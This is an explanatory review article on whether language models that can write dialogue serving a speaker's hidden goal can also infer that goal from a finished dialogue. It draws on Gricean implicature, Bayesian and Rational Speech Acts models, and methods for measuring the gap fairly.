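# The authoring-solving asymmetry: how well language models write dialogue for a goal and infer the goal from dialogue

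## Writing a conversation for a goal and finding the goal in a conversation

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given two characters and a goal for one of them, a model can usually write a believable conversation in which that character pursues the goal. Researchers have also tested whether models can infer a speaker's goal from a finished conversation. Several studies have found models weaker at this than their writing would suggest, and some have found the reverse.

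Suppose Ruth wants to borrow her friend Dan's car. She asks whether he is around this weekend, and he asks why. "No reason," she says, and then asks whether he ever got the car fixed.

In the writing task, *authoring*, the author knows that Ruth wants to borrow the car and has to write a conversation in which she tries to get it. In the reading task, *solving*, the solver sees only what Ruth and Dan said and has to name her goal, here by choosing from three candidates: to borrow the car, to invite Dan on a trip, or to make small talk.

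Her opening question fits all three. "No reason" suggests small talk, unless the solver suspects that she is holding something back. The question about the car makes borrowing more likely, although a trip may also need a car, and people ask about each other's repairs. Most readers would probably choose borrowing without being sure of it. The author did not have to weigh any of this, and could have written many other conversations that served the goal equally well.

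When the solver gets it wrong, it may have overlooked a clue, or the author may never have included one. Without the question about the car, for example, nobody could do much better than guess. Counting wrong answers cannot separate these cases, so several of the studies also have people read the same texts.

The gap matters in practice because models write dialogues that researchers then use to train and test models. In *Crossfeed* (2026), an audio model generates its own training dialogues and is instructed to include a request, promise, warning or similar act whose intent a listener can identify. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues built ToMATO, a test of reasoning about mental states, from conversations between two language models. Assistants also have to infer a user's goal whenever the user leaves something unsaid. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026)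 argues that long conversations fail mainly because models misjudge what users mean, rather than because they reason badly. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that models' replies varied only weakly with whether a person wanted help or support.

### Intent, implicature and theory of mind

*Intent* means what a speaker is trying to bring about or convey, whether or not she says it. The two can differ. Ruth is trying to borrow the car, but by saying "no reason" she is trying to convey, falsely, that she has no purpose in asking. One reader might report what she conveyed and another what she is after, and both would be right, so a test has to specify which one readers should report.

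*Conversational implicature* is meaning that a listener infers from an utterance and its context, beyond what the words state. The term comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the example of someone who asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener may infer that the friend is the sort of person to give in to temptation, though the reply doesn't state this. Grice explained such inferences with a Cooperative Principle, under which people expect each contribution to a conversation to suit its purpose. Under this principle he placed more specific maxims about giving the right amount of information and being truthful, relevant and clear. If a remark openly breaks a maxim, the listener looks for a further meaning that would make the remark cooperative.

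The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry gives a plainer example. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work, meaning that she is not going. If Alan had asked what she was doing that day, the same answer could have meant only that she was going to work. Barb could also have cancelled the implication by adding that she might be able to leave early. A solver therefore needs the surrounding conversation as well as the sentence to infer what she means.

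On this account an implicature is something the speaker *means*, so Ruth's wish for the car is not an implicature while she is hiding it. Grice's scheme does cover "no reason", because a speaker may quietly violate a maxim, in which case she is liable to mislead. If Dan sees through her, he has worked out her plan despite her efforts to hide it. If she had instead told him that her own car was dead and that she had a flight on Saturday, she would have been implying a request and expecting him to recognize it. Tests of hidden motives and tests of implicature both concern intent, but a reader could be good at one and poor at the other.

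People use the term more loosely than Grice defined it. The *Implicature* entry points out that he defined it for cases in which someone says that something is so, which leaves out what people convey by asking questions. Yet the same encyclopedia's article *Paul Grice* introduces the idea with "Could you close the door?", a question that hearers take as a request. Work on language models generally follows the looser usage, and much of it is about questions.

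*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason from them. To settle on borrowing, the solver has to suppose that Ruth wants the car, and perhaps also that she would rather Dan did not know it yet. The second supposition is about one person's thoughts about another's, which psychologists call a second-order mental state. ToMATO has questions about both these and simpler mental states. Theory of mind also covers more than goals. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) adopts a taxonomy with seven categories, including emotion, knowledge and perception. A model could do well on a theory-of-mind test by tracking who knows what, and still be poor at telling what anybody wants.

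### Three reading tasks

Studies of how well models read conversation have tested at least three different abilities, and results for one ability do not necessarily hold for the others.

The car dialogue is an example of *naming a speaker's goal across a whole exchange*. Clues accumulate over several turns, and the speaker may be trying to hide them. Taubenfeld and colleagues test a version of this with Fuse, a simulation in which models play all the characters and one character has a hidden motive. For example, a colleague is either supporting the user or undermining them. The simulated user then describes the events to an assistant, which has to name the motive. When ten people read the raw events of a simulation, the majority picked the assigned motive in 97% of cases. From the user's first message alone, the human majority was right 88% of the time, and none of the twelve models tested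 got above 81%. The researchers used a majority to find out whether the message held enough information, and 88% is good evidence that it did. It is weaker evidence about how an ordinary person would compare with the models, because a majority of ten is harder to beat than a single reader.

*Interpreting one indirect utterance* is a narrower task. In an item from Arai and Ren (2026), *DRInQ*, a timid house guest asks a host sitting beside an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The reader chooses among five meanings, which include a plain wish to know, advice to put on a jacket and a request to close the window. The answer depends on a single line and its setting, and the speaker normally wants the listener to understand. The equivalent for the car dialogue would be to ask what Ruth meant by her last question, rather than what her goal was from the start.

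A third group of studies has models judge whether a reply is appropriate. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) gives the example of the question "How old is the current king of France?" and the reply that there is no king of France. The judge has to recognise that the reply properly challenges a false assumption, but it doesn't have to name a goal. Similarly, a judge could approve "No reason" as a normal answer to "why?" without realising that Ruth wants the car. Success at this task is therefore only indirect evidence about solving.

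The writing tasks also differ. Arai and Ren's writers receive a question and an intent, such as scolding, and invent a situation in which the question would carry that intent. In Fuse, the models act out a motive over several scenes. Sieker and Zarrieß's "speakers" answer a question or fill in a missing word rather than write a conversation.

### What counts as an asymmetry

A model's writing and reading scores are in different units, so subtracting one from the other is not a reliable measure of the asymmetry. A writing score might be the share of dialogues that people find convincing, while a reading score is the share of goals that the solver names correctly. The reading score also depends heavily on how many candidate goals there are and how similar they are. With three candidates, random guessing is right a third of the time, and writing scores have no comparable baseline.

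A better comparison goes through people. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, state their hypothesis in this form, where *g* is performance at generating, *u* is performance at understanding and *t* is a task:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

This condition holds when people who match the model at generation exceed it at understanding by more than some reasonably large margin ε. The *authoring-solving asymmetry* is the same condition with authoring in place of generation and solving in place of understanding. A model shows it when people who author as well as the model are better at solving by more than ε.

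A low reading score does not establish the asymmetry, because the dialogues may be hard for people too. Suppose a model names the right goal in 70% of dialogues. If people who write as well as the model get 90%, the asymmetry is 20 points. If those people also get 70%, the model reads about as well as its writing would lead one to expect.

A high reading score does not rule out the asymmetry either. A model could read better than it writes and still show the asymmetry, if people who write as well as the model read even better than it does. This is plausible because people usually understand more than they can produce. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a study by Bornstein and Hendricks (2012) of more than 100,000 children, across many languages, in which comprehension typically came before production and exceeded it.

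Applied strictly, the definition requires testing both models and people on both tasks. Fuse includes human readers but no human writers. One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played all the characters, and it was not among the twelve models tested as readers. The results are good evidence that those twelve fall short of a human majority at reading, but Fuse has no data on whether any of them reads worse than it writes.

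It is also hard to say what "equally well" should mean for writing. An author can make a goal very easy to find by having the speaker state it. If Ruth opens by asking for the car, even a poor solver will get the answer. Good authoring presumably leaves the goal both findable and unspoken. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested something close to this with a game based on *Dixit*, in which a storyteller gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some of the other players guess it and some do not. Models played every part. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest total score, but all the other players guessed its picture in about 59% of its turns as storyteller. These models are from 2025, and their successors may be subtler. The result is a reason for caution about the claim that models write well, since part of their apparent skill at putting a goal into a text may be a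 habit of stating it.

### Names for the gap

Researchers have given the gap several names, each with a different scope. Arai and Ren use "generation-inference asymmetry" to describe how models produce plausible scenarios for a given intent but then often fail to recover the intended meaning. West and colleagues' "Generative AI Paradox" is much broader and covers images as well as text. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) uses "production-evaluation gap" for the difference between how well models solve mathematics problems and how well they grade other solutions. "Solving" is therefore production in that paper, whereas for dialogue it means reading a conversation to infer its goal.

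Two similar names refer to different asymmetries. Sieker and Zarrieß report a "listener-speaker asymmetry" that runs in the opposite direction, with many models better at judging replies than at producing them. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) is about formal language theory and contrasts producing strings from a grammar with recognising them, as the parser in a compiler does.

"Authoring" and "solving" both have precedents in work on test questions and puzzles, but not on dialogue. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) examined how models write commonsense questions and found that those which did better on an existing test also wrote better questions. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) found that models were better at solving puzzles than at writing them. OpenAI's o1 beat people at most types of puzzle, but no model could write one of Olympiad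 standard. No known work on dialogue uses "authoring-solving asymmetry" as a term, so the phrase is best taken as a description.

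## What probability theory says about the difficulty of each task

If *g* is a speaker's goal and *d* is a finished dialogue, then P(d | g), the probability of the dialogue given the goal, describes the conversations that people with that goal tend to have. Authoring amounts to drawing one sample from this distribution, and any reasonably typical sample will do.

The solver has the dialogue and needs P(g | d), the probability of each goal given the text. Bayes' rule supplies it:

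P(g | d) = P(d | g) × P(g) / Σ P(d | g′) × P(g′)

The sum runs over all candidate goals g′. P(g) is the *prior*, or how common a goal is before anyone reads the conversation, and P(g | d) is the *posterior*. Unlike an author, a solver therefore needs the likelihood of the text under every rival goal and the prior of each goal.

### The car dialogue in numbers

Suppose the three candidate goals for Ruth have these priors and likelihoods:

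| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the text | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow the car | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.31 | 0.625 |
| Invite Dan on a trip | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.0016 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Make small talk | 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.0028 | 0.44 | 0.125 |

The numbers are invented, and a real model would give a whole dialogue a far smaller probability, but only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the result.

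The text fits borrowing best, since it is five times as likely under borrowing as under small talk. But small talk is seven times as common, so an ideal reader answers "small talk". If an author wrote the dialogue for borrowing, a test that uses the author's label will mark this answer wrong, even though the reader reasoned correctly. On conversations like this one, always answering "small talk" would be right 44% of the time and always answering "borrow" 31%, so nobody can score much above 44%.

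In a balanced multiple-choice test, each of the three goals is correct equally often, so each has a prior of one third and borrowing becomes the most likely answer, at 0.625. An ideal reader would therefore answer differently on the test than in everyday life, even for the same text. A model that used everyday priors on a balanced test would score lower, while one that had adapted to balanced tests would overestimate how often its users' friends want to borrow a car. Asking for probabilities instead of a single answer helps somewhat, because it distinguishes a reader who gives borrowing 0.31 from one who gives it 0.01.

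### Solving with the author's own likelihoods

There is a serious argument that a model that is good at authoring should also be good at solving. A language model assigns a probability to any text in any context, so one can infer the goal by putting each candidate, such as "Ruth wants to borrow the car", in the context and multiplying the likelihood of the dialogue by that goal's prior. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) classifies texts this way, choosing the label *c* with the highest P(text | c) × P(c). It calls this a "channel" model, as opposed to a "direct" model, which estimates P(c | text). If a model writes well because its likelihoods are accurate, the channel method should make it a good solver too, provided it also has the right priors.

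The argument is valid, but it depends on conditions that may fail.

Fluent writing doesn't guarantee accurate likelihoods. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed that image models can produce good samples and still have poor likelihoods. A lookup table of stored training images produces convincing pictures but gives almost no probability to new ones. Similarly, a model that had memorised a few dozen good conversations about borrowing cars could pass a writing test and be useless for judging how likely Ruth's words are. A model can also have good likelihoods but produce bad samples. If a program draws from a good model 1% of the time and outputs noise otherwise, nearly all its samples are bad, but its log-likelihood is lower than the good model's by at most log 100, or about 4.6. On small images, differences between models can run into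 the thousands. Theis and colleagues point out that such a mixture would also classify images almost as well as the good model alone, so a model can be terrible at authoring and still be good at solving. These cases are constructed, and language models are first trained on likelihood itself, which is a reason to expect their likelihoods to be fairly good, although chat models then receive further training with other aims.

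Another condition is that the model uses its likelihoods when it answers a question. It may not, because a chatbot asked "What does Ruth want?" is predicting a reply to that question, and the reply need not agree with the probabilities the model would give the dialogue under each goal. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for such agreement in grammar. They compared which of two sentences a model gave the higher probability with which one it called better when asked. Across 21 open models, both methods were usually accurate but agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

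Asking a model to choose between options can work better than comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) compared the two methods on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is emphasized. For the larger Gemma 4 models, asking worked better by a wide margin. Pasternak explains that models rarely write emphasis unprompted, which makes the probabilities less reliable, and he suggests that the two methods may test different abilities, loosely like production and comprehension. The problem may be smaller when inferring goals, because the solver compares the likelihood of one text under several goals, and an odd style should lower all of those likelihoods together.

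*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument more directly. In one of its examples, a person says that they prefer reading social observers, and the model then completes "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The researchers compared how far the remark shifted the model's odds between the two names with the shift that Bayes' rule requires, given the probability the model assigned to the remark from a fan of each author. The correlation between the actual and required shifts ranged from about 0.48 to 0.74 and rose with model size. But every model's odds shifted too little, typically by 0.3 to 0.5 of the required amount on a logarithmic scale. Part of this shortfall may be an artefact, because the remarks were much less probable strings than the names.

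Under-updating of this kind would not reduce accuracy in a balanced test, but it could reduce it considerably elsewhere. A reader that shifted its log-odds by only 0.4 of the correct amount would treat the 5-to-1 evidence for borrowing over small talk as about 1.9 to 1. With equal priors, it would still choose borrowing. With everyday priors, which favor small talk, it would choose small talk even if the evidence for borrowing were 10 to 1, because it would treat that evidence as 2.5 to 1. An ideal reader would choose borrowing in that case. The models in this study had no chat training and at most about 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

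The last two conditions concern the task rather than the model. First, applying Bayes' rule requires a list of candidate goals, and outside a multiple-choice test nobody supplies one. A solver that never considers borrowing as a goal gives it a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) met the same difficulty in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using a version of Twenty Questions where the answer could be any animal. They had the model keep a shortlist and revise it after every question. Second, the dialogue has to contain evidence about the goal. If it is equally likely under all three goals, the posterior equals the prior, so the solver learns nothing about the goal from reading it.

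### Next-word prediction as inference about the writer

So far the likelihood method has been something that a researcher does with a model from outside. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models do something similar on their own account, because predicting words well requires it. On his account people produce text in three steps. A writer comes with beliefs *B* and desires *D*, forms an intention *I* to communicate something, and expresses it in an utterance *U*:

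(B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D)

I ~ p_intention(I | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(U | I)

A language model sees only the utterances. But earlier words are evidence about who is writing and why, and that affects which words come next. For a next word *w* after a text *x*, the rules of probability give

P(w | x) = Σ P(w | x, g) × P(g | x)

where the sum runs over goals. The last term is the solver's posterior for the text so far. A model that predicts the next word perfectly has to behave as though it had worked this out.

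Andreas illustrated the idea with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both sets even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and no byline. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each. A simple classifier identified the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for the first type of author, the network wrote propositions of that type 89% of the time. So the network had inferred something about the author and used it to write. Real text is much messier, but Andreas also cites a network that Radford and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy.

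He claims only that real models *sometimes* form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of other people in the text, and that these representations affect what the models write. If that is right, a model that has read Ruth's conversation should usually have some information about her goal, since it would help to predict her next line. A wrong answer about her goal would then often mean that the model had failed to use this information.

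The same formula suggests why authoring is easier. When the prompt states the goal, the model needs only P(w | x, g) and doesn't have to sum over goals.

Andreas gives two reasons why a model may fail to infer a writer's goal even where doing so would be useful. Training text seldom states what its writer wanted, so the model has to learn to infer goals without being corrected, and it may learn to infer the wrong thing. The models of 2022 also did a fixed amount of computation per word, whereas planning methods often search through many possibilities. Reasoning models relax the limit on computation by writing out intermediate steps before answering, but their training text still seldom states the writer's goal.

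### Listeners who invert speakers

Long before chatbots, linguists had wanted a mathematical version of Grice's account of how listeners work out what speakers mean. The standard one is now the *Rational Speech Acts* framework, or RSA, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012. As Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out, it has three layers, where *s* is the state of affairs that the speaker wants to convey and *u* is what she says:

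Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)

Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if utterance u is true in state s and 0 if false. C(u) is the effort of saying u, and α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best option. The last line is Bayes' rule with the speaker's probabilities as the likelihoods.

Their example has a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may use one word to pick out an object. The literal listener hears "blue" and splits the probability evenly between the two blue objects. A speaker who means the circle does better with "circle", which fits nothing else, so with α at 1 she says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a probability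 of 0.6 and the circle 0.4, because someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". Here too the prior can reverse the result, since the listener will favour the circle if it seemed more than one and a half times as likely as the blue square beforehand.

If a model's listener, which reads dialogue, inverted its speaker, which writes it, a model that authored well would also solve well, apart from errors in the priors. A large gap would mean that the listener does not invert the speaker. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this mismatch in *Assertion and Belief*, using sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." They asked 12 models how likely a speaker, Robin, was to say such a sentence in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations Robin might be in when she says it. They ran each model with and without reasoning. The listener accepted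 exactly the situations in which its own speaker would say the sentence in only four of these 24 cases. Without reasoning, listeners accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations that their speakers had ruled out, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range was 27% to 58%.

The listeners may still have been right. In one of the situations behind many of the mismatches, Robin has good evidence that something is true but cannot bring herself to believe it. Zheng and colleagues favour an account on which an ideal listener should accept that situation, so on that account the speaker is at fault. The study is good evidence that these models do not read by inverting their own writing, but it does not show that the models read badly, and it concerns a speaker's beliefs rather than her goals.

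RSA can also include goals. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, used a version for exaggerated prices, such as someone saying that a kettle cost $10,000:

L₁(s, a | u) ∝ Σ S₁(u | s, a, g) × P(s) × P(a | s) × P(g)

Here *s* is the true price, *a* is whether the speaker finds it expensive, and *g* is whether she wants to convey the price, her feeling about it, or both. The listener infers all three together. These goals cover only a single remark, so they are narrower than Ruth's.

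The researchers asked three models, all now old, how likely each true price was after such a remark. The answers correlated with people's judgements at only 0.37 to 0.53, largely because the models interpreted the numbers too literally. The researchers then asked the same models separately what kettles usually cost, which prices people find expensive, and what a speaker with a given goal would say. Combining these answers with the formula raised the correlation to between 0.76 and 0.80. Some of the improvement may come from parameters in the combined model that were fitted to human data. Even so, the models could evidently supply much of the information needed but did not use it when asked for the likelihoods directly. Giving them a worked example about what items normally cost raised the original correlation to between 0.60 and 0.77, and for every model this worked better than an example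 about the speaker's goals.

People combine the same two ingredients when they interpret pronouns. After "John praised Bill. He…", a reader considers who is likely to be mentioned next and whom a speaker would call "he" rather than name. Speakers tend to use pronouns for the subject of the previous sentence, so readers favour John more than they would from their expectations about the story alone. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, found this extra preference in three of four models, in one case at close to the human size. It appeared only with certain wordings of the question, which is hard to reconcile with a model that consistently infers meaning by considering how a speaker would choose words.

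However, models can read well without any explicit inversion. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), a listener guesses a number on a scale, for example from hot to cold, from a clue such as "early winter". The strongest models were nearly as accurate as people. Adding an RSA calculation did not significantly improve their guesses, but it did help them write clues. This makes sense because the RSA speaker model includes a listener model, and it chooses words according to how a listener would interpret them. Sampling from P(d | g) gives a text that is typical of the goal, but an author who wants readers to infer the goal must do some solving to find a text that is atypical of rival goals.

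RSA also assumes that speakers are trying to help. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) credits Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) with identifying this as RSA's most limiting idealisation, and adds a setting for whether the speaker is honest or deceptive. In Ruth's case, a cooperative speaker who wanted the car would hardly ever say "No reason", so a listener who assumes cooperation will almost rule out borrowing, while one who allows for concealment will treat the remark as weak evidence.

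### Clues spread over several turns

The likelihood of a dialogue is a product with one factor for each turn, given the turns before it. Dan's replies drop out if they don't depend on a goal that he doesn't know. The likelihoods in the car example could break down like this:

| Ruth's turn | Borrow | Trip | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether Dan is around | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "No reason" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
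| Asks about the car | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

With the everyday priors, a reader who stopped after "No reason" would give small talk a probability of 0.82. The question about the car should then lower it to 0.44, but a reader who had already decided might not revise that far. A reader who considered only the last question would give borrowing 0.40 and small talk 0.28, and so answer "borrow". That answer matches the author's label, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish this reader, who ignored evidence, from a good one.

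Current reasoning models can do the multiplication. Filbry and colleagues built an artificial world of invented proteins in which they could calculate the correct posterior after every experiment. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they also came close in cases that have no exact formula. Conversation is harder in one respect, because the reader has to estimate how likely someone who wants a car is to say "No reason." When a reasoning model fails to combine clues correctly, the cause is more likely to be a poor estimate of each clue, or a failure to notice that a remark was a clue, than an error in the multiplication.

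### Competing explanations and what each predicts

When a model infers the wrong goal from a dialogue that a model wrote, the error has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may apply at once.

A model may infer the wrong goal because the goal is *unrecoverable* from the dialogue. If so, competent human readers should miss the author's label about as often as the model does, and tend to choose the same wrong goals. Adding one revealing line should help both people and models. If people find the goal easily and the model does not, this explanation is wrong.

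The model may have *wrong priors*, or it may draw *over-strong inferences* from thin evidence. If its priors are wrong, its wrong guesses should mostly be goals it considers common, and telling it the true proportions should correct many of them. Over-strong inference should show up mainly in dialogues with no hidden motive, as when a model reads a scheme into real small talk. A test in which every dialogue has a hidden motive would miss this. It is not clear whether models infer too much or too little from the evidence. *On the Same Wavelength?* found that people's guesses varied more than the models' and suggests over-confident listeners as one possible reason RSA did not help with reading, but the models that Imran and colleagues tested adjusted their guesses too little.

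Information about the goal may be *present but unused* when the model answers. If so, applying Bayes' rule to the model's own likelihoods, or probing its activations, should find goals that its answer misses. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) reports such a result for hidden instructions. Prompting the model to compare rival goals should also narrow the gap between authoring and solving, without giving it new facts.

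The model may instead *fail to combine evidence across turns*. If so, it should judge each clue sensibly when shown it with only the necessary context, but still get the whole conversation wrong. Accuracy should fall as more irrelevant turns separate the clues, even though the correct posterior stays the same. Multiplying the model's own turn-by-turn judgements should recover the lost accuracy. If the product is also wrong, the model is misjudging individual turns.

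## How the gap can be measured, and what distorts the measurement

The most direct test is a *round trip*, in which a model turns a goal into a dialogue and readers try to turn the dialogue back into the goal. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw up the goals, and the wrong answers that readers will see beside each one. Doing this before any dialogue exists stops them from fitting the options to the text.
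2. The model receives one goal and a setting, for example that Ruth wants to borrow Dan's car and would rather not say so, and writes the conversation. This goal is the author's label.
3. The researchers delete the goal from the record, along with any title, stage directions or reasoning that the model wrote around the dialogue.
4. They check what remains for leaked wording. A search for "borrow" catches the obvious cases but misses "could I have it for the weekend?", so somebody also has to read for lines that state the goal in other words.
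5. The same model names the goal in a new session, with no memory of having written the text. Other models and people do the same, with identical instructions and options.

If researchers discard dialogues that state the goal outright, they should report how many. A model that states the goal outright in half its dialogues is a poor author, but the remaining half wouldn't show this.

*The Generative AI Paradox* used an early test similar to this one. In one task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote an article from a summary and then had to pick out that summary from several. People first checked that the articles were correct, and people also answered the same questions. The researchers didn't test people on their own writing, but assumed people would do almost perfectly.

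### Writers against readers

Suppose that two models and a group of people write 100 dialogues each, and all three then read all 300. With invented figures, the number of goals recovered might be:

| Writer | Model A reads | Model B reads | People read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 62 | 80 |
| Model B | 50 | 72 | 80 |
| People | 58 | 70 | 90 |

Each row compares readers on the same dialogues. On A's dialogues, A recovers 60 goals and people recover 80. Each column compares writers with the same reader. The right-hand column is a reasonable score for authoring because it counts how often people recover the goal the writer was given.

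The diagonal shows how well each writer infers the goal from its own dialogues. B beats A by 12 points on dialogues that people wrote, 22 on B's own and only 2 on A's, so each model seems to have an advantage of about 10 points on its own text. The score of 90 for people reading dialogues that people wrote may include a similar advantage.

Even this table isn't enough to tell whether A shows the asymmetry. People read A's dialogues better than A does, but they also write more readable ones, and the definition compares A with people who write as well as it does. To find those people, the researchers would have each participant both write and read dialogues, then look at the reading scores of participants whose own dialogues scored about 80.

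*On the Same Wavelength?* compares clues from people and from language models in a game of guessing a number from a clue, with both people and models as guessers. When the model Qwen3 32B guessed, its own best clues led to an average error of 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, against 9.9 for clues from people. When people guessed, the average error was 11.6 for Qwen's clues and 9.0 for people's. A test with Qwen as the only guesser would therefore have suggested that it gives better clues than people do. Part of Qwen's advantage with its own clues probably came from the method used to produce them, which chooses among candidates by how a language model would interpret them. The human clues were also selected, since the dataset keeps the best one for each problem.

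### Recoverability

If raters find 95% of a model's dialogues plausible and the model recovers the goal from 60% of them, the 35-point difference means little, because the two scores are on different scales. For example, if Ruth's goal is to get the car, a chat about the weather can be entirely plausible even though nobody could infer her goal from it.

It makes more sense to compare the model's recovery with people's. Take the 100 dialogues by model A again. People recover the author's label in 80 of them. The model recovers 60, of which 55 are among those 80:

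| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| People wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

*Recoverability* is how often competent human readers identify the author's label, which here is 80%. The model missed 40 goals and people missed 20, so the model's shortfall against people is 20 points. The 25 dialogues that only the model got wrong are the best evidence of poor reading. The 15 that both the model and people got wrong are more likely due to poor writing. The model also got 5 of the 20 goals that people missed, but this is no sign of special insight, since guessing among three options would get about 7.

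The model infers the goal correctly in 55 of the 80 recoverable dialogues, or 69%, which is a fair estimate of how often it finds a recoverable goal. The 31-point gap between the model and people on these dialogues overstates the difference, because people score 100% only as a result of the dialogues being selected using their own answers. A fresh group of readers would do somewhat worse.

Researchers also have to say whether "people recover" refers to a single reader or a majority, since a majority is harder to beat, as in Fuse.

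It can be very hard to recover what writers felt from their text, even when they write about themselves. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then asked other people and five language models to label the same posts. Agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did better than the people, mainly because they caught more of the emotions the writers had reported (50%, against 24% to 29%). Without human readers for comparison, the models' low scores would have looked like a failure specific to models. A writer's intention could be just as hard for a stranger to infer, though the study covered only emotions.

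### Which answer is right, and which dialogues count

If an author writes Ruth's dialogue for borrowing and most readers say "small talk", a model that says "small talk" is wrong by the author's label but right by the human consensus label. The two labels agreed on 81% of an ordinary sample of Arai and Ren's items, so the choice between them matters in practice. Scoring by the author's label tests whether the original goal was recovered from the dialogue, while scoring by the consensus label tests whether the model reads dialogue as people do. The consensus label favours people whenever the same readers define the answer and take the test.

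Selecting dialogues because models failed on them is a more serious problem. Suppose a test's builders want hard items, so they keep only the 40 dialogues that model A got wrong. On these, A scores 0 and people score 25 out of 40, so A's shortfall rises from 20 percentage points to about 63 without any change in how well A or people read dialogue.

Test builders more often use a panel of models, keeping the items that fewer than half of the panel can solve. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows why this penalises the panel's members. A member's vote matters only when the other votes leave the item right at the threshold. The item is then kept if that member fails it and dropped if that member solves it, so a model's own vote can never raise its score. With randomly drawn panels of eight, members lost about 4 points on a coding benchmark and 6.5 on a set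 of exam questions. With 96 members, the loss on the coding benchmark fell to 0.4 points. Members also lost 1.2 points on their answers to a differently worded prompt, which were not used in the vote.

Filtering for difficult items can also select flawed ones. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that one such filter kept a disproportionate number of items that human annotators disagreed on. A filter like this, applied to dialogues, would presumably keep many whose goals nobody can infer.

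Other faults make the shortfall look too small. A weak reader scores about as well as people do if Ruth asks for the car outright, or if the conversation stops after "No reason" and everyone is close to guessing. Low recoverability identifies the unfinished dialogues, but the blunt ones score very well on it, so the round trip needs a separate check for leaked wording.

### Options and graders

Picking the right goal from a list gets harder as the wrong options become more similar to it. "Borrow the car" is easy to pick out when the other option is "sell Dan insurance" and much harder when it is "get Dan to drive her". In *The Generative AI Paradox*, GPT-4 chose the right summary of an article every time when the wrong options were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways, while people's accuracy stayed high.

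The number of options matters too. A common correction for guessing is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

With three options, 60% becomes 40% and 80% becomes 70%, so the 20-point shortfall grows to 30 points. With ten options, the same raw scores become 56% and 78%, a shortfall of 22 points. The formula assumes that a reader either knows the answer or picks at random from all the options, which is unrealistic if one of them is implausible.

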